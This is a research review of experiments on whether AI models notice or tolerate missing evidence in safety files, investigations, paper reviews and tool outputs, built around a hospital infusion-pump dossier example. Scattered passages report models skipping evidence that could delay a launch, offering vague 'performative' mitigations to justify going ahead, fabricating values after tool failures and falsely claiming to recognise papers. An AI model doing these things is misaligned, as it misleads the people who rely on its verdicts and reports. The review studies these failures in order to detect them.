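A key premise of DeepMind's case was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as threat modeling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, with no formal threat modeling or worked examples. Even with a checklist, a model could easily have missed this gap if it checked only whether the case mentioned evidence for the premise.

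They also found counterexamples, such as the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and required no exceptional stealth. Here, knowledge of past failures showed that the premise was doubtful as well as poorly supported.

DeepMind declared other gaps, listing several defeaters and stating that the argument would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The sentence in version B of the dossier has the same weakness.

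Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, although they weren't sure DeepMind had used it to make one. It may have been exploratory research, and some of the missing material may exist inside the company. Nobody knows the total number of gaps, so we can't tell how many the six reviewers missed. Finding the known gaps took about four person-months of full-time work, which explains the appeal of using a model, but no model reviewed the same case for comparison.

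### Removing evidence before a decision

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes evidence from a safety file and asks a model whether to approve the file. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes planting an error in a safety case and asking the decision-maker to find it, but reports no results for models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) lets models choose whether to read safety evidence before deploying a system, but doesn't test whether they notice that some is missing.

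In the closest experiment, *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave models case files based mainly on reports about transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. A model could request items from an index over several turns. It then had to either close the case with a cause or leave it open and state what was missing, so the instructions didn't push it toward a definite answer.

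In 23 cases, Bi and colleagues silently removed the evidence that supported the conclusion, along with its entries in the index. As a control, they removed the same number of other items. A model whose decisions depend on the evidence should close far fewer cases when the supporting evidence is missing.

| Model | Closed, other items removed | Closed, supporting evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
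| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 93% | 87% |
| The same Qwen model after training on example investigations | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% |

Gemini and the untrained Qwen model closed nearly as many cases without the supporting evidence as with it. Removing the evidence reduced the number of cases GPT-6 Sol closed by much more, but the comparison favors GPT-6 Sol because Bi and colleagues defined the supporting evidence as the items it had cited.

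A model could also have been right to close a case if the remaining items established the same cause. Bi and colleagues looked separately at 20 cases where a check had found no sign that other items repeated the removed evidence. In these cases, Gemini's closure rate was 7 percentage points higher without the supporting evidence than in the control, while GPT-6 Sol's was 35 points lower. The samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that Gemini's conclusions depended on the missing items.

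Some of the cases had gaps from the start. In one, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found low compression in an engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official investigators could not determine why the engine lost power. The untrained Qwen model treated the low compression as proof of engine failure and closed the case. Gemini also closed it, but wrote that the precise reason for the low compression could not be determined. Gemini's answer is evidence that it noticed a gap and tolerated it, while the quoted part of Qwen's answer gives no sign that it noticed the problem.

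A model can leave a case open without noticing that evidence is missing. The Qwen model left 19% of the officially undetermined cases open before training and 94% after. But when the trained model declined to close a case, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, so some of its restraint may have been general caution. Gemini left fewer of the undetermined cases open (59%), but it described what was missing much better when it declined to close a case.

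## Decisions made when the model knows evidence is missing

Gemini's verdict in the plane case was an example of tolerance, which is easier to study when the prompt points out the gap. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Omer Tafveez tells models that safety evidence is available, or might be, and lets them launch a system without reading it. A model that launches anyway has almost certainly detected that it hasn't seen the evidence, so we can ask whether accepting the gap was reasonable.

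### Reading the report or launching without it

Tafveez's benchmark, SAFE, gives the model a professional role in healthcare, fraud detection, cybersecurity, content moderation or drug discovery. In the healthcare version, the model is a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an emergency triage assistant, and who can first ask for its clinical validation report. Four things vary:

- the chance that the evidence reveals a problem (10%, 40% or 70%)
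- how serious such problems have been in similar projects, on four levels from a mislabeled setting to bias against a protected group
- the cost of reading the evidence (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that asking for it triggers a review that may cancel the project)
- the form of the evidence (a report on offer, a report that may be in the project's files, or unspecified background records)

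With five fields, this makes 900 settings. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a delayed or canceled one scores 0. Each model went through every setting five times. The table shows how often each model read the report when one was offered.

| Model | All settings | Trivial problems | High-severity problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
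| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The severity of a possible problem affected the decision to inspect far more than its probability did. Raising the severity from trivial to high increased o3's inspection rate by 74 percentage points, while raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased it by 13.

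In a separate test of 50 scenarios with background records instead of a named report, all four models read the records every time when there was no penalty for doing so. With a 60-point penalty, Opus read them 72% of the time, Sonnet 32%, GPT-5.5 33% and o3 18%. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had tended to skip reading in them before, so the rates don't represent the whole benchmark.

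### When skipping pays

We can work out from the payoffs when a model should skip reading the evidence. Let p be the chance of a problem and c the penalty for reading the evidence. We assume that any problem would make the launch fail, and that a model that finds one halts the launch.

Average score for skipping = 100(1 − p) − 150p

Average score for inspecting = 100(1 − p) − c

The difference is 150p − c, so inspecting is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, less the cost.

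| Chance of a problem | Free | 10 points | 30 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

Skipping leads to a higher score in two of the twelve combinations and makes no difference in one. In the 50-scenario test, where reading reduced the score by 60 points, skipping would often have been the right choice if only the score mattered.

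The assumption fits only the two more serious severity levels, though. A trivial problem, such as the mislabeled setting, gives no reason to stop the launch, so anything spent on reading about it is wasted. Reading about a problem at the next level, a slight loss of quality in 2% of cases with a patch available after launch, probably isn't worth much either.

This makes o3 look less careless than its 48.3% alone does. It mostly skipped evidence about minor problems. For high-severity problems, it skipped 11% of the time, and skipping is the better choice in 17% of the combinations in the table. Opus, by contrast, often paid to read about problems that couldn't have changed its decision.

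Probability should have a fairly weak effect on inspection even if a model weighs expected costs and benefits. The models said they did this in nearly all their explanations, which Tafveez sees as a mismatch with the weak effect. Suppose a model followed the table for the two serious levels and never spent points to read about the two minor ones. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% would increase its inspection rate by only 25 percentage points across the four inspection prices. Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and o3 increased theirs by 21, 14 and 13 percentage points, so they responded too little to probability by this standard, but not by much.

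A model that skipped a 60-point report when there was a 70% chance of a serious problem did not necessarily make a mistake, either. The prompts don't give the chance that such a problem would make the launch fail. If it is 60%, launching with a known problem loses 50 points on average, so halting saves 50 points instead of 150. The report is then worth 35 points (70% of 50), less than the 60 points the model would give up for it.

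Some changes in behavior are harder to defend. Tafveez took cases where models had skipped the background records and described the evidence as a report instead. The new wording added no information about the likelihood or severity of a problem, yet it led the models to inspect in 48 to 80% of these cases. A named report might reasonably seem more useful than old files, but only 20 to 68% of the explanations mentioned the change. These were borderline cases, and across the benchmark the form of the evidence made no difference in 74 to 97% of matched settings.

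o3 also came close to avoiding evidence because of what it might reveal. When reading was free but any problem would have to be fixed, possibly delaying or canceling the project, its inspection rate fell from 100% to 40%. Without the mention of delay or cancellation, the rate was 86%. GPT-5.5 and Opus read the records every time under both conditions. Skipping free evidence can make sense on points if a minor problem might cancel a launch that would have succeeded, but for a problem that would make the launch fail, it can't. None of the models' explanations for skipping in the main benchmark described ignorance as useful, which doesn't rule out that it influenced them.

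In the main benchmark, the warning about cancellation had the opposite effect. Asking for the report triggered the review, and GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet inspected nearly every time. Tafveez suggests that such language may make inspection look like standard procedure, but didn't test this.

All these judgments depend on the scoring. The 100 points for a successful launch cancel out of the comparison, so the value of inspecting is the loss from a failure times its probability. If the penalty for a failure were 1,500 points, even a 10% chance of one would make the report worth 150 points, and skipping it would not be the better choice at any of the point deductions used for inspecting. A hospital choosing a reviewer for drug pumps would probably prefer Opus, despite its unnecessary inspections, to o3, which inspects more sparingly.

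### Launching with the finding in hand

Models that inspected were then shown a problem of the stated severity. They could halt, proceed, or partly reduce the risk and then proceed. At the two serious levels, Opus and Sonnet always halted, GPT-5.5 halted in 94% of cases, and o3 halted in 88%.

Across all findings, o3 halted more often than Opus (71% against 53%). Tafveez takes this as a sign that the models that look for evidence most are not the most cautious once they have it. Much of the difference is probably because o3 skipped most of the trivial problems, so a larger share of the findings it saw were serious.

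Models often used partial mitigation to justify a launch without resolving the problem. Tafveez had a language model label mitigations as "performative" if they were vague or didn't address the cause of the problem. It gave that label to 94% of o3's partial mitigations, 91% of GPT-5.5's, 64% of Opus's and 20% of Sonnet's. In one case, o3 wrote that a partial mitigation could be implemented quickly, but never described it.

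These percentages are approximate. The labels for this stage matched one human annotator's in 68% of cases and another's in 81%, while the two annotators agreed with each other in 82%. The prompt also asked for a few sentences of reasoning but not for a plan, so some models may have left out a specific measure they could have given. When Tafveez replaced manageable findings with ones that were harder to mitigate, all four models halted in every selected case.

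For version B of the dossier, the equivalent would be "approve, with additional monitoring of alarms". The hospital could reasonably reject that answer unless it included who would check the alarms, how often, and after what result the hospital would stop using the pump.

SAFE also differs from a review of the dossier in that it offers the model a choice between reading and skipping, while a hospital that asks for a verdict might not mention that the model can request anything. In SAFE, the missing evidence exists or may exist, and the model only has to give up points to read it. In version B, nobody has run the alarm test, so the model would have to ask the manufacturer to run it or refuse approval. The calculation still applies if c is the cost of running the test. With SAFE's scoring and the invented risks from earlier (20% for version B and 67% for a noticed gap in version A), a result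 would be worth about 30 points in version B and 100 in version A.

### Missing tests as clues about a patient

Sometimes nobody can get the missing evidence before the decision, so the decision-maker has to use its absence as information. For example, intensive care staff order some tests mainly when they are worried about a patient, so the absence of such a test can be a good sign.

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025, revised 2026), examined whether language models use such clues. They took the records of 500 patients admitted to a coronary care unit as emergencies and asked models for the probability that each patient would die, based on measurements from the first 48 hours. They handled missing measurements in four ways:

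1. They left them out, which makes the gap silent.
2. They listed them as "Not measured", which declares it.
3. They told the model to analyze why measurements were missing and whether that was informative.
4. They told the model that missing values reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable.

The table shows *log loss*, a measure of error that penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. Lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.69.

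| Model | Left out | "Not measured" | Told to analyze why | Told it means stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

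Declaring the gaps hardly changed average accuracy, but it improved predictions for some patients and worsened them for others, so the models had not ignored the words "Not measured". Placeholders helped models find deleted lines in AbsenceBench, but here the models also had to work out what a gap meant.

The gaps contained useful information. The log loss of a simple statistical model trained on the hospital's records fell from 0.58 to 0.52 when the model also received a list of which measurements were missing.

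Telling the models to analyze the gaps worsened the predictions of the four largest. The larger Qwen models tended to raise their estimates of the risk of death, apparently treating a test that no one had ordered as a cause for concern. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, made much the same mistake.

Every model did best when the prompt explained what the gaps meant. That explanation gives away the answer, and if a model generally overestimates the risk, it could improve the score just by lowering every estimate. But the patients whose predictions improved tended to be those the statistical model had predicted better with the list of missing measurements, so the explanation probably did more than lower every estimate.

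Examples from the same hospital helped the smallest model use the declared gaps. After 50 example patients, its log loss was 0.60 with the label "Not measured" and 0.84 without it. The benefit was much smaller for the larger Qwen models, and the largest did slightly worse with the label.

The explanation that worked in the coronary unit would be dangerous for the dosing dossier, because a missing alarm test doesn't indicate that the alarms work. All the models that predicted deaths were small compared with today's leading models, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

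### Whether admitting a gap lowers the verdict

If model reviewers mark down a file because it admits a gap, manufacturers have a reason to leave evidence out without saying so. A machine learning researcher interviewed for *REAL ML* (2022) had a similar worry about human reviewers, and described disclosing only a few known limitations so as not to give them "fuel" to attack the paper.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) is the most direct test of model reviewers. Guo took 21 published or publicly reviewed machine learning papers and made two versions of each. One version left out the authors' statements of limitations and negative results, typically about 1,300 characters. The other left out a similar amount of background text, so that length alone couldn't explain a difference. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the papers and estimated each one's percentile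 among all submissions to a conference.

Hiding the limitations didn't help the papers. It lowered their estimates by 1.1 percentile points with the two GPT models and 1.4 with Opus, though both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The intervals' upper ends are gains of 0.1 points with the GPT models and 0.8 with Opus. Opus accepted the same four papers whether or not their limitations were hidden.

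These models did not give papers lower scores for disclosing limitations, and gave only slightly lower scores for omitting them. The scores don't show whether the models noticed the limitations even when the paper didn't mention them, or gave them little weight in either version. A limitation in a good paper is usually less serious than a missing alarm test, and 21 papers are too few to show how reviewers treat the worst gaps.

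Newer Claude models may look especially favorably on disclosure. From Opus 5 on, they listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50 to 67% of their reviews of another set of papers, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. Guo didn't run the deletion test on Opus 4.6, and the result might not hold for that model. The two versions apply different standards, since on 183 random submissions Opus 4.6 favored accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%.

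In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 conference papers, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six models reviewed both versions. The table shows how often each version got the higher score, and how often a reviewer would have accepted only that version.

| Reviewer | Confident scored higher | Cautious scored higher | Only confident accepted | Only cautious accepted |
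|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers preferred the confident version. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed their decision only because they accepted nearly everything.

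The score gap between the cautious and confident papers seems to come mostly from a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the cautious papers lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident papers significantly higher. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered the scores from all three models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this way.

The cautious versions were extreme in style, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. They also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency, partly because of the hedges. A reader who sees "appears" and "may" throughout a paper could fairly conclude that the evidence is weak, so some of the penalty may be a reasonable response to the weaker claims.

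The two results are compatible because Guo removed specific admissions, such as a setting where a method fails, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues added doubt throughout the text. For a manufacturer, this suggests that one plain sentence about the missing alarm test would harm a reviewer's assessment less than vague caution throughout the dossier. However, the studies used different reviewers, so newer models may also be more tolerant of both specific admissions and general doubt.

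A model's judgment can also depend on what the author admits. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, changed only the statement about the use of AI in 150 papers. Six reviewing models gave no significant penalty when the statement admitted help with writing, code or research, but all six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done all the work. The result shows that a model can accept minor admissions and still mark down a major one, although using AI isn't a gap in the evidence. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three model reviewers gave lower scores to papers about the limitations and risks of AI than to matched papers. This finding is less relevant because those papers studied limitations as their subject and weren't necessarily admitting their own.

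The incentive also affects models whose reports other models grade. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a grader that rewards only the absence of false claims favors omission. It proposes grading three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one excessively hedged, and checking that the faithful one gets the best score for reporting. Models already differ in how much they disclose. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 models tended to acknowledge uncertainty or limitations in their conclusions, while Qwen models more often left them out.

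Disclosure can also steer a reviewer. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) compared reviews of 500 papers with the limitations their authors had stated, and found that model reviews followed those statements more closely than human reviews did. It warns that authors could direct a model's attention to easily fixed weaknesses by disclosing them. A manufacturer could do the same by admitting that its study of nurses was small and leaving out the alarm test. The model might then write a review that seems critical because it discusses the number of nurses, but approve the dossier without mentioning alarms.

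## Working out whether a gap was missed or accepted

If a review discusses the number of nurses and approves version A, the hospital still can't tell from that one review whether the model missed the absence of the alarm test or noticed it and accepted it. The hospital can estimate how often each happens by having the model review three versions of the dossier many times.

### Three versions and a formula

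The hospital compares versions A and B with a complete dossier that differs from them only in including the alarm failure test, with a satisfactory result. It runs every review in a new session, so that the model can't carry information from one version to another, and records three approval rates:

- *C*, for the complete dossier
- *D*, for version B, which declares the gap
- *S*, for version A, which is silent about it

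Let *n* be the share of version A reviews in which the model notices the gap. We assume that when the model notices the gap, it approves version A as often as it approves version B. When it doesn't notice, we assume that it approves version A as often as the complete dossier. Then

S = nD + (1 − n)C

and therefore

n = (C − S) / (C − D)

Suppose C is 95%, D is 40% and S is 85% (all invented). Declaring the gap lowers approval by 55 percentage points, but leaving the test out silently lowers it by only 10, so n is 10/55, or about 18%. The table shows what this implies for 100 reviews of version A.

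| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap noticed | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Gap not noticed | 78 | 4 | 82 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

This model noticed the gap and accepted it in about 7 of the 85 approvals, and missed it in the other 78. If we know only that the model approved version A, the chance that it had noticed the gap is about 9%.

The hospital can also check the table against the 15 rejections, about 11 of which should name the missing alarm test. If only two do, something else probably lowered the approval rate, and 18% is too high. Shah and colleagues found that judges often object for other reasons. When their judges had only the documents, they objected to between 10 and 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, but no judge wrongly called the standard outdated more than once.

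Estimating n precisely takes many reviews. With 200 per version, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference between C and S is about 6 points. That error alone puts n anywhere between about 8% and 29%. With 1,000 per version, the range is 13% to 23%.

These ranges assume that the reviews are independent, but 200 reviews of one dossier would not be. They also don't account for differences between gaps. In a pilot, Shah and colleagues gave Claude a record with gaps, and it still caught 10 of the 11 relevant errors it had caught without the record. In the main test, where most of the gaps were different, it missed 8 of the 17 it had caught without the record. A hospital that deleted only alarm tests would learn little about how often the model notices a missing security section.

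### When declaring the gap changes little

The method fails when D is close to C. If C is 95%, D is 90% and S is 92%, the formula gives n = 60%, but with 200 reviews per version the margin of error is larger than the whole range from 0 to 100%. If D equals C, the formula divides by zero. A model like this approves about as often whether or not it has information about the gap, so its approval rates can't show whether it noticed.

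Sometimes a model gives a verdict despite a gap because the reply format allows nothing else. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning about a suspect tool result still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of runs. Many of them mentioned the warning, so they had evidently processed it. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The hospital should therefore offer "no decision until we have more evidence" as a reply to all three versions. Otherwise, D may be high only because the model had to choose between two verdicts.

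A model that rejects nearly everything causes the same difficulty, since C and D are then both low. Scores can help, because the formula also works with average scores in place of approval rates. Guo found that two GPT models' ratings of conference papers separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, while the same models' percentile estimates reached 0.66 and 0.72.

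All three rates must also come from the same model version. On 60 random submissions, Gemini 3.8 Flash favored accepting 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. If the hospital measured C before a model change like that and S after it, the result would be meaningless.

### Tests that already compare these versions

The published design closest to these three versions comes from Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, who tested models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They ran each question under three conditions:

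1. The index was intact.
2. They had removed the passages with the answer, and the search tool returned other passages as usual.
3. They had removed the same passages, and the tool replied that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

These conditions correspond to the complete dossier, version A and version B. The formula applies if we count any response other than an abstention as going ahead. The study doesn't give abstention rates for the intact index, so C is unknown, but it can't exceed 100%. Since a lower C would lower n, setting C to 100% gives the highest possible n. The table shows the results for 257 questions from one dataset.

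| Model | Abstained, silent gap | Abstained, declared gap | Highest possible n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 15.2% | 90.7% | 17% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 21.4% | 99.6% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | – |

The Qwen models nearly always abstained when the tool declared the gap, so when they answered questions with a silent gap, they had probably missed the gap in most cases. If the smaller model had answered 90% of the questions with the intact index, its n would be 6%.

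Sonnet and Opus hardly reacted to the declaration, so the formula can't be used to tell whether they missed a gap or accepted it. They had reason to go ahead because they could often answer from memory. Across both datasets, they correctly answered 39% of the questions without any supporting passage after the tool had declared the gap. They couldn't recall the alarm test results for a new pump, so their D for the dossier might be much lower.

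The estimate for Haiku depends heavily on how the tool words the declaration. When the tool returned only a code for "no result", Haiku abstained on 25.3% of the questions, which puts the highest possible n at 62%. When the tool also suggested trying another search or answering "unknown", Haiku abstained on 69.6%, which lowers the highest possible n to 22%. Both calculations use the same silent-gap runs, so the drop comes from the change in wording, not from Haiku noticing fewer gaps.

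The declaration also replaced the irrelevant passages, so the models had less material to build an answer from. When the tool kept the passages and put a warning above them, the smaller Qwen model abstained on only 20.6% of the questions. The warning was only that the passages might be irrelevant, which is milder than the other declarations. Version B resembles this arrangement, though, because it keeps its other five sections.

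Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured directly how often models notice faults. Six models worked through tasks with software tools that sometimes failed, and a judge who didn't know the condition coded whether the model treated a result as a problem. The models treated a result as a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault, 91.3% with an explicit error and 58.8% where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. In the formula, n is (58.8 − 26.8) / (91.3 − 26.8), or about 50%.

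That figure can't be applied to version A, because most of the quiet faults changed a value and so were commissions. The explicit errors were also different faults, such as timeouts and missing tools. Coding noticing and plan changes separately gave a more useful result. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. They completed about as many tasks, so a test that recorded only the outcome would have missed these differences.

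Explicit errors also changed behavior in other tests of tools. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused a value from a failed tool in 42.2% of cases when the failure was silent and in none when it was explicit. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents invented answers most often, in up to 38% of runs, when a tool returned only part of the data. Version A is also partial data, since five of its six sections are present.

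### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the model responds the same way to a gap it finds itself as to one the manufacturer admits. But admitting a gap may make the manufacturer look honest, which would raise D. Silence may also look like concealment, and in the earlier invented example it pointed to a much higher risk of a bad result. In either case, the model would approve less often when it notices a silent gap than when the gap is declared. If it approved 20% of the time after noticing a silent gap, instead of 40%, n would be 10/75, or 13%.

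A neutral marker helps separate the effect of the manufacturer's candor from the effect of the gap. The hospital's software could insert "Section 6, alarm failure test: not in this file" in place of the manufacturer's statement. If approval is about the same with either sentence, candor probably has little effect.

A marker for missing evidence has to be plain, or a model may handle it worse than an obvious gap. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a lookup tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool returned an error, the model always reported the failure honestly or at least warned that its answer might be unreliable. When the tool reported success but gave "[REDACTED]" as the value, the model stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining in 45.3% of cases. That figure was only 3.5% when the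 output broke off before the value.

To test for suspicion of concealment, the hospital could leave version A unchanged and state in its own instructions that the dossier has no alarm test and doesn't mention one. The model's approval rate would then directly estimate how it treats a silent gap once it has been told about it. However, the model might treat a notice from the hospital as a request to reject. Models do react differently to different sources. In the search tests by Chandradevan and colleagues, Sonnet and Opus abstained on about 3% of questions when the tool declared the gap, but on 17% when the system prompt told them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence.

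The model may also fail to use a declaration. If it uses the declaration in only 80% of version B reviews, the formula overstates n by a quarter, and the true figure is about 15% instead of 18%. If moving the declaration to the start or end of the dossier lowers D, the hospital should use the lower figure, though the earlier caution about added emphasis still applies.

Deleting the alarm section also makes the dossier shorter and removes a favorable result, so the model might approve version A less often simply because the file looks thinner. The control is a complete dossier from which the hospital has deleted the same amount of irrelevant text. If the model approves that version 91% of the time, 91% should replace C, and n falls to 6/51, or 12%.

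Guo's experiment on authors' admissions used a control like this. One model marked the passages to delete, and a second checked that the supposed admissions described weaknesses. For the dossier, someone who knows infusion pumps should choose the irrelevant text, because a model that overlooks the need for an alarm test might also misjudge what is irrelevant.

All of these errors raise n, so 18% is more likely to be too high than too low. It could still be too low, though. Version B rules out an innocent filing error, so the model might be stricter with it than with a silent gap it has noticed. If the model approved 60% of noticed silent gaps, n would be 10/35, or 29%.

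The model might also assume that whatever the dossier leaves out is fine. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) criticizes a standard test of medical calculations for treating anything a patient's note doesn't mention as absent or normal. Under that convention, a note that never mentions coughing blood gets the same score as one that rules it out. A reviewer that does this could approve version A more often than a complete dossier with a mediocre alarm result, which would make n negative. Bi and colleagues saw something like this when Gemini closed slightly more investigations after they had removed the supporting evidence. The complete dossier therefore needs a clearly satisfactory alarm result. If n falls below 0 or above 100% by more than chance would explain, that suggests an assumption has failed.

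The last control is to supply the hospital's list of six required items in half of the reviews. The list may also make the model stricter, so the hospital has to supply it with all three versions. Suppose that with the list, C is 94%, D is 25% and S is 30%. Then n is 64/69, or 93%, compared with 18% without the list. The fall in D from 40% to 25% shows that the list made the model stricter about a gap it had already been told about, but most of the fall in S came from noticing the omission.

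### Asking, reading and checking

A simpler approach is to ask the model, after it approves version A, whether anything was missing. But the question prompts a new search, so a model that replies that there was no alarm test may have worked that out only after being asked. The hospital can put the same question to the model in a new session, where it has not already reviewed the dossier. If the model names the alarm test equally often in both cases, the hospital learns what the model can find when asked, but not whether it noticed the gap during the original review.

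The model's account of its own review is also unreliable evidence. Guo found that 19 of 284 reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 included a claim to recognize the paper, but all 19 papers first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release, so it can't have seen them in training. A claim to have noticed the missing test could also be false.

Reasoning traces are better evidence because the model writes them before anyone asks. They need a strict coding rule, and Tsvilodub and colleagues provide one. A sentence counts only if it states that something is missing, unknown or too ambiguous to allow a solution. Applied to version A, it would work like this:

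- "I should check whether they tested the alarms" doesn't count, because it is only an intention to check.
- "Assume the alarms work" doesn't count, because it doesn't mention that evidence is missing.
- "There is no alarm test, so assume the alarms work" counts.

Counting approvals that follow a remark like the last one gives a figure comparable to Gu and colleagues' rate of abstention given detection. The hospital should code traces from complete dossiers in the same way, since models can report problems when no one has planted a fault, at a rate of 26.8% in Kraishan's work.

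Coders may still struggle to identify models that noticed a problem and explained it away, which is the category that matters most here. Kraishan first tried to separate these from models that acknowledged the problem, but a human and the judge agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47). Agreement rose to 0.69 when they coded only whether the model had treated the result as a problem. For the dossier, it is safer to code whether the trace mentions the missing test and to take the decision from the verdict.

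A model's stated reason for approving is weaker evidence than its mention of the gap. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, o3 usually justified skipping evidence by weighing costs and benefits, but raising the stated chance of a problem to 70% in such cases changed its decision only 9% of the time. Changing one fact and rerunning the review is a better test of what drives a decision.

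Item-by-item checks helped Fox and colleagues catch more omissions, but they have a different limit. A model that reports the alarm test as absent when asked about it specifically can find the gap, but it may not have looked for the test during an open review.

The hospital could also require a short status line before every verdict, such as "required evidence: complete" or "incomplete". When Sethi and colleagues made Gemini 2.5 Flash write whether its lookup had succeeded or failed, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This safeguard is promising, but it's unclear whether the status line made the model check the result or only let it report a failure it would have registered anyway.

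An optional code, like the one Shah and colleagues gave their judges for reporting conflicts, interferes less. The judges used it only twice on correct answers, so Gemini's frequent use of it on faulty answers was probably not indiscriminate. But even an optional code can change the review. Claude's correct catches rose from 9 to 13 when the code was available.

### Patterns that support each verdict

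No single probe is decisive, but they have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is worth more than a strong result from any one.

| Probe | Suggests the model missed the gap | Suggests the model accepted the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | S is close to C, and D is much lower | S is close to D, D is high, and C is clearly higher |
| Reasoning trace | Approvals rarely mention the missing test | Approvals often name the missing test |
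| Optional code for missing evidence | The model uses it for version B but not version A | The model uses it for version A and approves anyway |
| List of required items | S falls much more than D | S falls about as much as D |
| Question about the alarm test alone | The model finds the gap only when asked | No clear prediction |

The probes can also disagree. Suppose the approval rates give n = 18%, but in its traces the model names the missing alarm test in half of the version A reviews and almost never does so for complete dossiers. If it approves the other half at the usual 95%, it must approve 75% of the dossiers in which it noticed the gap to reach an S of 85%, compared with only 40% when the manufacturer declares the gap. The formula would have counted most of these approvals as failures to notice, because it applies the 40% rate to every gap the model notices, declared or not.
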